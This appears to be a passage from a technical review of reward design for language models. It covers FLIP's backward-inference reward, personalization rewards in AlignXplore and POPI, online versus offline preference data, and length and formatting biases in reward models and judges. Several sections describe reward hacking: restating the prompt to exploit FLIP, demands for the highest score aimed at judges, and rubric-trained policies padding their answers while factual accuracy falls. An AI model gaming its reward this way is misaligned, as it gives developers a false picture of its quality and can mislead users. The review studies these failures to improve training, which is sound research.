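For a fixed instruction $x$, the first term on the right is constant, and the rest is a conditional change with the instruction as the added text. Ranking responses by how well the instruction can be recovered from them would therefore discount wording that is predictable after any prompt, at least if one consistent model supplied all the probabilities.

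Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, turned this idea of recovery into a reward without computing any of these probabilities. In their method, FLIP, a language model sees only the response and writes the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The reward is the F1 score for word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, which combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of the real instruction's words that appear in the guess. If the instruction is "Name the capital of France" and the guess is "What is the capital of France", four words match and the score is 0.73. The guess "State which city governs France" means much the same but scores 0.2, because the reward is now sensitive to the wording of the instruction rather than the response.

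They tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on RewardBench2, where a reward model has to find the best of four responses and guessing gives 25%. The comparison was with the same models as judges that rated responses singly, ranked all four or compared them in pairs:

| Subset | Single ratings | Ranking of four | Pairs | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 19.5 | 27.3 | 24.2 | 59.6 |
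| Factuality | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Precise instructions | 12.2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| Average | 17.3 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 34.5 |

FLIP is clearly good at spotting off-topic responses, which the Focus subset tests. On the other three subsets it averages 26%, barely better than guessing. Its large relative advantage over judges is partly due to some judges doing worse than guessing. With stronger models, the advantage on Focus nearly disappears. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7% there with FLIP and 76% as a judge.

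To study length, Wang and colleagues selected prompts for which all four responses were short, all medium or all long. FLIP beat the judges in every group, by the widest margin on long responses, which contain more clues about the instruction. The researchers left out a subset of one-word answers because these contain so few clues. Because the lengths within each comparison were similar, this test doesn't show whether FLIP scores longer responses higher than shorter ones. Padding could lower a response's score if it leads the model to infer requirements that the instruction never contained, but restating the task at length could raise it.

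Restating the instruction is also the obvious way to exploit the reward. When the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a rejected response, FLIP became less accurate but remained more accurate than judges subjected to attacks designed for them, such as a demand for the highest score. The researchers also note that responses that begin by repeating the instruction are fairly rare and often good. Both observations concern text written without FLIP as its target, but a policy trained with FLIP would have a direct incentive to copy its prompt.

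The one training experiment gave modest gains. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with GRPO on 12,000 real user prompts. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3% to 64.6% with FLIP and to 63.5% with single ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, it rose to 64.9% with FLIP and 64.1% with single ratings.

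## Why responses written in advance make the reward noisy

A reward that scores stored text also depends on who wrote the text and what its label records. This matters in personalization, where a model adapts its replies to a particular user. In 2025, Jia-Nan Li and colleagues trained AlignXplore, a model that reads a few of a user's past choices and describes what the user seems to like, so that another model can write suitable replies. They tried a generation-based reward and a judging reward on the same kind of stored pairs. The judging reward worked better, and they attributed the generation-based reward's poor results to fluency, length and the use of responses written in advance.

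### The AlignXplore experiment

The training cases come from AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions that covers 90 dimensions of preference, such as formality. The policy receives four preference pairs from one user, reasons about them and writes a description $d$. A good description should lead to replies that the user likes, so the ideal reward is an online one:

$$R_{\text{online}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim G(\cdot \mid x, d)}\big[\text{Align}(o, U)\big]$$

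Here $x$ is a new post by user $U$, $o$ is a reply that the downstream model $G$ writes with the help of the description, and Align measures how well the reply suits the user. Computing this takes fresh replies and the user's reaction to them. The AlignXplore team used a stored pair instead, with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Their generation-based reward is

$$R_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{1}\left[\log\frac{G(y_w \mid x, d)}{G(y_w \mid x)} > \log\frac{G(y_l \mid x, d)}{G(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

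The description earns 1 if it raises the log-probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The judging reward is

$$R_{\text{jud}} = \mathbb{1}\big[J(y_w \mid x, d, y_w, y_l) > J(y_l \mid x, d, y_w, y_l)\big]$$

where $J$ is the probability that a judging model, given the description and both responses, assigns to each response being the preferred one. (Both rewards are also 0 if the output breaks the required format.)

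The team started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They first fine-tuned it on good descriptions from a stronger model for 3,980 cases (a "cold start"), then ran GRPO on 7,000 other cases with four descriptions per case. They tested it on 3,000 AlignX cases and on P-Soups, a dataset about expertise, informativeness and style that they did not use in training. The table shows how often each kind of description met each reward's condition. Guessing would succeed about 50% of the time.

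| Text given to the downstream model | AlignX, judging | AlignX, generation | P-Soups, judging | P-Soups, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's raw history | 50.33 | 48.13 | 38.12 | 69.49 |
| Description from the starting model | 57.63 | 48.60 | 51.22 | 69.87 |
| AlignXplore, generation-based reward | 61.67 | 49.40 | 56.94 | 71.82 |
| AlignXplore, judging reward | 65.33 | 49.30 | 62.61 | 78.98 |
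| True description from the dataset | 64.63 | 53.03 | 81.20 | 86.92 |

The model trained with the judging reward had higher judging accuracy on both datasets, by 3.7 and 5.7 points. This is unsurprising, since the judging reward optimises that measure. Generation accuracy on P-Soups is better evidence, because the same model led by 7.2 points on the measure that the other model was trained for. On AlignX, neither model's generation accuracy was better than guessing.

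The training curves also differed. The judging reward rose steadily, even without a cold start, while the generation-based reward fluctuated around 0.5.

The team's explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate any of the three causes. Both rewards use offline pairs, so the age and origin of the responses can't explain the gap unless they degrade a probability-based reward more than a judge's verdict. The team reports no run with pairs of equal length, with responses reworded in the downstream model's style, or with online responses. The rewards also differ in that the judge compares the two responses side by side, while the generation-based reward scores each one separately. Either reward can be used to select the cold-start examples, so the two models may have started from different data.

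### Testing the measure with true descriptions

AlignX and P-Soups both supply true descriptions of what each user prefers. These descriptions should score well on generation accuracy if it is a good measure. On AlignX they score 53.03%, with a standard error of 0.9 points over 3,000 cases, so the signal is real but very weak. On P-Soups they score 86.92%, which is higher than their judging accuracy. So the same formula can be nearly useless on one dataset and quite reliable on another.

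The noise is easier to appreciate as a number of pairs. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that true descriptions are better than raw histories, and scores each kind of text on $n$ independent pairs. For the difference between the success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ to equal two standard errors, $n$ must be

$$n = \frac{4\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For generation accuracy on AlignX, the rates are 0.5303 and 0.4813:

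$$n = \frac{4\,(0.2491 + 0.2496)}{0.0490^2} \approx 830$$

| Measure | True description | Raw history | Pairs needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX, generation | 53.03 | 48.13 | about 830 |
| AlignX, judging | 64.63 | 50.33 | about 94 |
| P-Soups, generation | 86.92 | 69.49 | about 43 |
| P-Soups, judging | 81.20 | 38.12 | fewer than 10 |

On AlignX, the generation measure needs roughly nine times as many pairs as the judge. The pair counts are minimums. With exactly this many pairs, the observed difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, and the developer would need about twice as many to reach two standard errors in 80% of attempts. Scoring both texts on the same pairs would probably reduce the number needed. The last row makes the judge look better than it is, because its score with raw histories is well below chance, which suggests that the judge has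 its own bias.

The same arithmetic makes the flat training curve weaker evidence. Each update used 128 cases, and when the success rate is close to one half, the average over 128 independent cases has a standard error of 4.4 points, almost as large as the whole gap between raw histories and true descriptions. Sampling four descriptions per case reduces this noise only partly, because all four are scored on the same pair. Even a policy that wrote the true description every time would earn an average of only about 0.53, which on a noisy curve would look much like a reward hovering around 0.5.

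True descriptions are not a strict upper limit, however, since the judge did slightly better on AlignX with AlignXplore's descriptions. The team warns that an accurate description may not suit the model that uses it. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this warning. Its method rewrites preference profiles for a particular task and downstream model, and improved results in 33 of 39 combinations. The average gain was 7.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.3 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the weakness on AlignX may therefore come from how the downstream model uses the description.

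### Stored pairs that do work

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, also trained a model to describe users, with a generation-based reward on stored pairs, and on some datasets it worked very well. Their reward uses the same two conditional changes as AlignXplore's, which we can call $\delta_w$ for the preferred response and $\delta_l$ for the rejected one, but it keeps the size of the gap between them:

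$$R = \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a description with changes of +6 and +1 gets a reward of −0.47, and one with changes of +2 and +1 gets −0.64. AlignXplore's version would give both 1.

The downstream model, Llama 3.2 3B, stayed frozen while the policy learned to write descriptions. Chen and colleagues then measured how often a description widened the log-probability gap in favour of the preferred response. Rearranging the terms shows that this measure is the same as AlignXplore's generation accuracy. Where the data included a persona for each user, GPT-4o also compared replies written with a description to replies written without one.

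| Dataset | Accuracy, untrained descriptions | Accuracy, trained | Win rate, untrained | Win rate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX (explanations for five levels of education) | 55.6 | 71.5 | 47.4 | 63.8 |
| Review (sentiment and conciseness of reviews) | 51.9 | 91.8 | 57.7 | 81.0 |
| Roleplay (dialogue with complex personas) | 53.3 | 54.8 | 39.4 | 55.4 |
| AlignX, from demographic details | 57.7 | 60.4 | | |
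| AlignX, from preference pairs | 48.6 | 50.2 | | |

Offline responses don't rule out a useful generation-based reward. But the result in the last row, the closest to AlignXplore's setting, stayed at chance even though Chen and colleagues trained on 92,000 AlignX cases, 13 times as many as AlignXplore used for reinforcement learning. Two teams with different models and different versions of the reward therefore got the same poor result on data from the same source.

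The kind of preference may explain the contrast. A preference for simple explanations affects the wording of nearly every sentence, so the evidence adds up over the whole response. Two forum replies may differ in dozens of ways, of which only one or two matter to the user. Length could even help on Review and P-Soups, because some users there want concise or informative text, which makes length part of the preference. Neither team tested these explanations.

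Probabilities can still give an accurate reward on forum text. When Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the downstream model on AlignX and put the user's raw demographic details in the prompt, accuracy reached 92.5%. With preference pairs in the prompt instead, the same procedure reached only 56.0%. So the reward depends on both how well the scoring model predicts this kind of text and how much the available information reveals about the user.

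### Where the noise comes from

A stored reply by a person contains words that the scoring model would rarely choose, and their log-probabilities can move a lot for reasons unrelated to the user's preference. The reward adds up all these movements. Suppose a description really does favour the preferred response by 2 in log-probability, and both responses have 200 tokens. Suppose also that each token's log-probability varies by some additional random amount, independently of the others. The outcome depends heavily on the size of this variation:

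| Standard deviation per token | Standard deviation of the difference between responses | Chance that the preferred response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 63% |
| 1.0 | 20 | 54% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a correct description can end up barely above chance. If a model's own text varies less from prompt to prompt than unfamiliar text does, its replies would belong nearer the top of the table. A judge can also be wrong about a pair, but its verdict is not a sum of 400 separate fluctuations.

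Differences in style between the stored replies also add noise to the reward. Two people who answer the same forum post may differ in tone, vocabulary and length, and neither may write like the downstream model. A description written in one person's tone can raise the probability of that person's reply, and dividing by the reply's probability without the description doesn't cancel the difference in length. If the downstream model had written both replies, they would share most of its habits, and much of the effect of style would cancel in the comparison.

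The label also adds noise because it records only that a user preferred one old reply to another. It doesn't show that either reply was good, or that the user would like what the model writes from the description. For example, a user who wants reasons with every recommendation might have picked a rude reply with reasons over a polite one without any. A description such as "prefers blunt answers" would then rank the pair correctly but lead the model to write replies the user dislikes. This affects the judging reward just as much, because it uses the same labels.

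*POPI* reports an experiment in which the score on stored pairs was a poor guide to the quality of new replies. Chen and colleagues trained the description writer and the downstream model in alternation, using Llama 3.2 1B for both, and the descriptions grew to about 2,050 tokens. When the researchers gave these descriptions to the original, frozen downstream model, generation accuracy was 57.8%, which is above chance, but the model's new replies won only 17.0% of comparisons with replies written without a description. With descriptions from ordinary training, which keeps the downstream model frozen throughout, accuracy was 69.4% and the new replies won 52.5% of comparisons.

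Roleplay shows a milder mismatch in the other direction. Training raised accuracy by only 1.5 points but the win rate by 16. The two measures agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80 across 27 combinations of method and dataset. Stored pairs are therefore often a reasonable substitute for new replies, but accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that the new replies are good.

### Online and offline responses in preference training

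Research on DPO compares online and offline responses more directly. Its findings apply to AlignXplore only indirectly, because DPO trains a policy to write the responses themselves, while AlignXplore trains one to write a description that changes their probability.

By 2024, several researchers had argued for online responses. Tajwar and colleagues found that methods that sample from the current policy generally work better in practice. Tang and colleagues studied why offline methods fall behind. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites their work for the point that DPO can struggle with text unlike its training data because it never explores. WPO, a 2024 method, keeps the stored pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write.

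*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar advantage in multilingual training. DPO on its own responses improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's responses, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper concludes that the origin of the data matters, not its quality, but using a different model's responses can change their quality too. Aya-3B's responses improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings, but they may still have been worse than what EuroLLM-9B could write.

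Sun and colleagues found that offline responses sometimes work better. They trained three models with DPO in two rounds. In each round they used either stored UltraFeedback responses or responses from the model itself, and the same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
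|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been trained extensively on preferences, gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones in the first round. Zephyr, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from the stored ones in that round, but its own responses became far more useful afterward. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, did better with stored responses throughout.

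Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first, a weak model can't write responses that the preference model rates highly, so sampling from it yields few good examples, and it learns more from a varied collection written by others. Once its own responses are good, quality matters more than variety. They tested this idea on Zephyr with a third set of responses, written by Llama 3, that were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, training on these raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored responses. In a second round, after a first round on stored responses, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more stored responses and 12.5 for Zephyr's own.

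That second round also helps separate the effect of a response's quality from the effect of which model wrote it. Responses that Llama 3 had written in advance still produced most of the gain that Zephyr's own responses did. Without the correction for length, the two sets produced nearly the same win rate, 37.0% and 36.9%. Length also complicates the first round, where training on stored responses more than doubled the length of Zephyr's answers, while training on its own responses lengthened them by about half. The corrected win rate should remove most of this effect, but the experiment doesn't control for length.

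To decide which data to use, Sun and colleagues have the preference model compare the policy's own responses with the stored ones for the same prompts. They recommend training on the policy's responses if those win most of the comparisons. Before any training, Llama 3's responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, so the rule favors the policy's own responses only for Llama 3, which matches the first-round results. The rule failed once for these models. After a first round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons but still learned more from stored data.

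The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Online pairs can expose ranking errors by the current policy that fixed pairs may never cover. But online pairs contain only what the policy already produces, so they are better at reshaping its behaviour than at extending it.

### What online feedback costs

AlignXplore rejected online responses because collecting the necessary user feedback would be prohibitively expensive. One pass over its 7,000 reinforcement learning cases, with four descriptions each, would require at least 28,000 new replies, each judged by the user it was written for. Any competent annotator can provide labels for ordinary preference training, but here only that user knows whether a reply suits their taste.

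A language model can stand in for the user if it has the user's true description. AlignXplore used GPT-4 this way to evaluate replies on 400 cases from each dataset. Replies based on AlignXplore's descriptions beat those based on the starting model's descriptions 57.0% of the time on AlignX and 53.3% on P-Soups. The paper reports this test only for the version trained with the judging reward, so the test doesn't show which reward leads to better replies. Using such a judge during training would avoid the need to ask users, but every description would still require generating a new reply and calling the judge again.

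Developers can save compute by sampling from the current model once, before training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes labelling such a batch and mixing it with older pairs, which avoids running a judge during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses a similar approach for agents that do long research tasks. A fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, and the developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst. After they removed pairs without a clear winner, about 21,000 pairs were left for DPO.

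The pairs in *OffSeeker* are offline, meaning they don't change during training, but they start out in the model's own style. That should reduce the noise from unfamiliar wording, at least until the policy has moved away from the model that generated them. For a model like AlignXplore, such pairs would still need labels that reflect each user's taste.

### The judge's probability in AlignXplore+

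The successor to AlignXplore kept the stored pairs and the judge. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained AlignXplore+ with the probability that a judging model $M$ gives to the user's actual choice:

$$r(d) = p_M(y_w \succ y_l \mid d, x)$$

Using the judge's probability as the reward preserves differences that a right-or-wrong verdict discards. If four descriptions lead the judge to give the preferred response probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, the original reward is 1 for all four, and the policy learns nothing from the group. With the new reward, the group baseline is 0.725, and the advantages before standardization are −0.175, −0.125, +0.075 and +0.225. But the new reward also depends on how confident the judge is, so if the judge is confident for bad reasons, that confidence will affect what the policy learns.

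AlignXplore+ also updates its descriptions as more of a user's history arrives. During training, the policy writes several descriptions from the early history, and the program picks one at random for the policy to update several times. An early description is supposed to earn extra reward for being a good basis for updates:

$$R(d_i^{\text{early}}) = r(d_i^{\text{early}}) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(d_j^{\text{late}})$$

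In the formula as written, the second term is the same for every early description, so subtracting the group baseline would cancel it if the program normalises the early descriptions separately. But Liu and colleagues report that removing the term lowered accuracy on AlignX from 73.7% to 71.0% when the model updated its descriptions in stages. Either the program does something that isn't in the formula, or the drop is mostly variation between runs.

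On AlignX, AlignXplore+ reached 75.0% with the full history, compared with 66.6% for AlignXplore under the same test conditions. The new form of the reward can't account for the whole gain, because Liu and colleagues also switched to a different 8-billion-parameter starting model and used far more data. They used about 541,000 examples for fine-tuning and 112,000 for reinforcement learning, while AlignXplore used 3,980 and 7,000. They attribute the gain to broader data together with the finer-grained reward, but they report no run that replaces only the judge's probability with a right-or-wrong verdict. Reinforcement learning as a whole improved the result, since the model scored only 65.0% without it.

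The reward for AlignXplore+ did not rise steadily without initial fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with the format and distribution of the training data. In the first AlignXplore study, the judging reward rose steadily even without this fine-tuning, so a judge alone doesn't guarantee stable training.

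## Length and fluency in rewards based on judged quality

When a reward is based on a response's judged quality instead of its probability, extra words no longer automatically lower the reward. This may be one reason why AlignXplore's judging reward worked better. But experiments with reward models, language-model judges and human raters show that length and fluency still confound judging rewards, although extra length can now raise or lower the reward.

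### Training with a reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues ran the experiments that started this line of work in 2023, training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings: WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. In WebGPT, people supplied the labels. Stack uses upvotes to choose between answers to technical questions. RLCD uses pairs of dialogue replies from a model told to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

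Rewards were compared within length bands 20 tokens wide to separate out the effect of length. The win rates in the table come from a set of prompted OpenAI models, which compared new responses with those of the starting model on 500 prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
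| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less precise than it looks because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both models. When a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the average answer at 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

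The reward for length alone was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer earned 0.64 and a 156-token answer earned 1, whatever they contained. This reward came within two points of the learned reward model in every setting.

A bias toward long answers in the models that judged the comparisons can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight samples gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty made the policy lengthen its answers with descriptive text instead of repetition. Without the penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Whatever the cause,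 training on the learned reward models should have improved the answers more than training on length did, and by this measure it did not.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model for Anthropic's HH dialogues and also found that the reward rose strongly with length.

### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong preference

In all three of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer response won slightly more often than the shorter one:

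| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward and length within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

An imbalance of 55.7% seems too small to produce a correlation of 0.72. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that could see only which response was longer would fit the WebGPT labels best with a score gap of

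$$\log\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

The gap is small, but it is in the same direction for every prompt. If the reward model learns little else, most of the variation in its scores will track length. It evidently learned little else on WebGPT, where it was only about six points more accurate than always picking the longer response.

The reward models' scores on the training pairs support this account. For most pairs, the models kept scoring the two responses almost equally. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs they got confidently right and the shorter one in pairs they got confidently wrong. However, imbalance can't be the only cause, because the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the pairs by length.

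Formatting enters the reward in the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared preferred and rejected responses in four collections of preference data:

| Data | Who chose | Words, preferred and rejected | Share with bold text, preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | people | 192, 160 | 7.6%, 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325, 239 | 42.8%, 16.8% |
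| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198, 175 | 3.2%, 2.6% |
| RLHFlow | mixed | 167, 140 | 2.4%, 1.7% |

Better models may write longer answers and use more bold text, so these differences don't prove bias. UltraFeedback has the smallest gap in length, perhaps because its preferences come from GPT-4's separate ratings of helpfulness, honesty and other qualities.

For a cleaner test, the researchers removed one kind of formatting from a response and left everything else unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8%. FsfairX, a widely used Bradley-Terry reward model, chose the version with bold text 95.5% of the time but the version with emojis only 15%, so reward models don't always favour added formatting.

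Zhang and colleagues also measured how few biased examples it takes to teach such a preference. They removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained the format in question, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted version in 200 test pairs:

| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
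| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. With 200 test pairs, the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be noise, but the larger rises could not. The set-up favours the bias because the filtered data contain no pairs that contradict the added ones. Ordinary data contain many badly formatted winners and well-formatted losers, which should slow the learning of the bias. The preference still carried over to the policy when the researchers used biased reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct. After DPO, the model used bold text and lists even more often than before.

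### Current reward models can penalise length

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites reports from 2020 through 2026 of a link between reward and length, but the direction of that link now varies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model chose first between an incorrect answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then between the same incorrect answer and a version of the correct one that a language model had lengthened to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should do equally well on both comparisons.

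All five models showed a significant difference. The oldest, a DeBERTa model from 2023, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was long. Several of the newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Lengthening an answer may also have introduced mistakes or made it tedious, which could justify some penalty, but a tedious correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

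*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a milder bias in ordinary use. A reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The winners were only 7.5% longer than the losers on average, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The longest response won 30.8% of the time. *PIKA* takes this as a sign that length doesn't dominate, which seems fair, but the longest response still won about 1.5 times as often as the 20% expected by chance. The correlation also pools all the prompts, while training depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, where the correlation could be stronger or weaker.

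### Rubrics that reward content

A rubric replaces an overall verdict with a list of criteria, such as "mentions the risk of dehydration" or "contains no incorrect statements". A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Because the criteria are explicit, developers might expect length to affect this reward less than it affects a single overall score.

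Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria: nine that each require a piece of content and one that forbids errors. A short, accurate answer that meets four of the content criteria earns 0.5. A long answer that meets seven of them but contains a factual error earns 0.7. The policy learns to write the long answer, even though the judge applied the rubric correctly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on medical questions, and its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Criteria that reward the presence of content made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and the share of them that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that reward the absence of something bad, or that require the judge to check correctness, made up 8.6% of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6%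 to 49.6%.

Within a prompt, length had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting presence criteria and almost exactly zero with meeting absence criteria. However, these figures compare checkpoints of the same training run. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Absence scores barely changed, which left little variation for length to correlate with. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and suggest reweighting the criteria as a proper test.

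Three strong judges using the rubrics chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. When judging without rubrics, the judges were instructed to favor a short, fully accurate response over a longer one with several errors, which may have contributed to the reversal. The longer answers contained more errors, but mainly because they contained more claims. The share of an answer's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria it met.

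Overall quality fell in both the medical and the science experiments, whether policies were trained with GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The drop was smaller with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Rubrics and grounding rewards that shorten answers

Rubrics don't always make answers longer. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed the physician-written criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, into 29 general ones. A language model picks the relevant ones for each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. Answer lengths moved in the opposite direction from those in the May study:

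| Training | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 683 |
| Fixed general criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' criteria for each prompt | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

One of the 29 criteria is that the response should not be long, redundant or verbose. The training program also puts the selected criteria in the policy's prompt, so whenever this one applies, the policy is both told to be brief and rewarded for it. The tasks also matter, because many involve writing something like a clinical note from given facts, where the original model tended to add findings that nobody had reported. Another criterion forbids such additions.

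The physicians' own criteria also shortened answers. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that absence criteria make up 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 8.6% in the rubrics they trained on. That fits their explanation, but the models and tasks differ, and Yang and colleagues report no run without the brevity criterion.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward, which makes their comparison much easier to interpret. One of their rewards is for grounding. An answer earns 1 if the source document or reliable general knowledge supports every factual sentence, and 0 otherwise.

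Such a reward depends on length much as the probability of a response does. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of passing, a ten-sentence answer earns a reward of 1 about 60% of the time, and a 30-sentence answer only 21% of the time. The policy can therefore raise its reward just by writing less. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, responses shrank sharply within a few training steps, and training required an added penalty for very short answers.

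The table shows the results with that penalty. The rubric reward counts how many key points an answer covers, and the combined reward adds the two and a small term for relevance. "Claims" is the number of factual sentences per answer, "grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "coverage" is a score from 0 to 1 for key points.

| Model and reward | Claims | Grounded | Coverage |
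|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 16.0 | 21.4% | 0.46 |
| Grounding only | 11.7 | 41.2% | 0.33 |
| Rubric only | 36.0 | 9.7% | 0.55 |
| Combined | 24.9 | 27.3% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek 8B, untrained | 19.4 | 20.6% | 0.36 |
| Grounding only | 8.6 | 51.2% | 0.16 |
| Rubric only | 34.5 | 14.9% | 0.53 |
| Combined | 17.8 | 38.2% | 0.46 |

With the same starting model and the same prompts, the rubric reward led to three times as many claims as the grounding reward for Qwen and four times as many for DeepSeek. So the direction of the length effect depends on what the criteria reward. A reward that only penalizes mistakes is no more neutral with respect to length than one that only credits content.

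### Judges that favour predictable text

A language model acting as a judge assigns a probability to every response it reads, and this probability may affect its verdict even if its instructions don't mention it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' responses.

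One study measured GPT-4's preference for its own responses when it acts as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap may overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and some of the 278 votes against it could have been careless ones that an unbiased judge would also disagree with.

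To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. They left out GPT-4 because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. Four of the six remaining judges favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up test. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written the response themselves. The researchers conclude that models favour their own text because it is familiar.

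This comparison doesn't hold length constant. Longer responses often have lower perplexity, so a preference for long answers could look like a preference for predictable ones.

*Fairness or Fluency* (2026) suggests that predictability accounts for only part of a judge's verdicts. For the judge M-Prometheus 14B, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variance. At equal perplexity differences, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when the alternative was also in English.

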